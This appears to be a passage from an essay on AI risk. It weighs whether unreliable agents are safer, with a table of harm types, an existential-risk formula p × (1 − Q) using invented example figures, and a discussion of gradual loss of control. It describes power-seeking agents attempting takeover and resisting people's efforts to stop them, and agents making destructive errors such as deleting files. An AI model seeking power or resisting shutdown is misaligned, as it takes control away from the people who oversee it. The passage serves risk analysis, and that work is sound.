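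Whether unreliable agents are safer therefore depends on what the harm requires.

| Kind of harm | Source of the follow-through | Effect of unreliable agents |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own takeover | The agent | Each attempt is less likely to work |
| Misuse | A person, who can check the work and try again | The person makes slower progress |
| A destructive error | None needed | The harm is more likely |
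| Gradual loss of control | Institutions that hand over one decision after another | People may delegate more slowly |

Limiting what an agent can do protects against its errors, whether or not it becomes more reliable. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an agent that can read a database but not change it. It can't wipe the data directly, but it could still do harm if people or other systems acted on its mistakes.

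Even a global disaster might not destroy humanity because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people are spread around the world and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why no survivors could adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If p is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once it happens, the existential risk from such catastrophes is p × (1 − Q).

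Unreliable execution could raise both p and Q. Suppose reliable agents with bad aims have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and then work against recovery, so that Q is 80%. The existential risk is 1%. Now suppose unreliable agents have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident but don't hinder recovery, so that Q is 99%. A catastrophe is twice as likely, but the existential risk falls to 0.1%. These figures are invented, but Carlsmith gives the reason for the higher Q. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, while an agent that seeks power would resist people's efforts to stop it.

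This calculation leaves out a gradual loss of control, which might involve no catastrophe. People could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had no realistic way to take them back. No agent would have to plan this. Unreliable agents might slow this process, because people are reluctant to delegate to a system that deletes their files, but that protection would weaken as agents got better at ordinary work.
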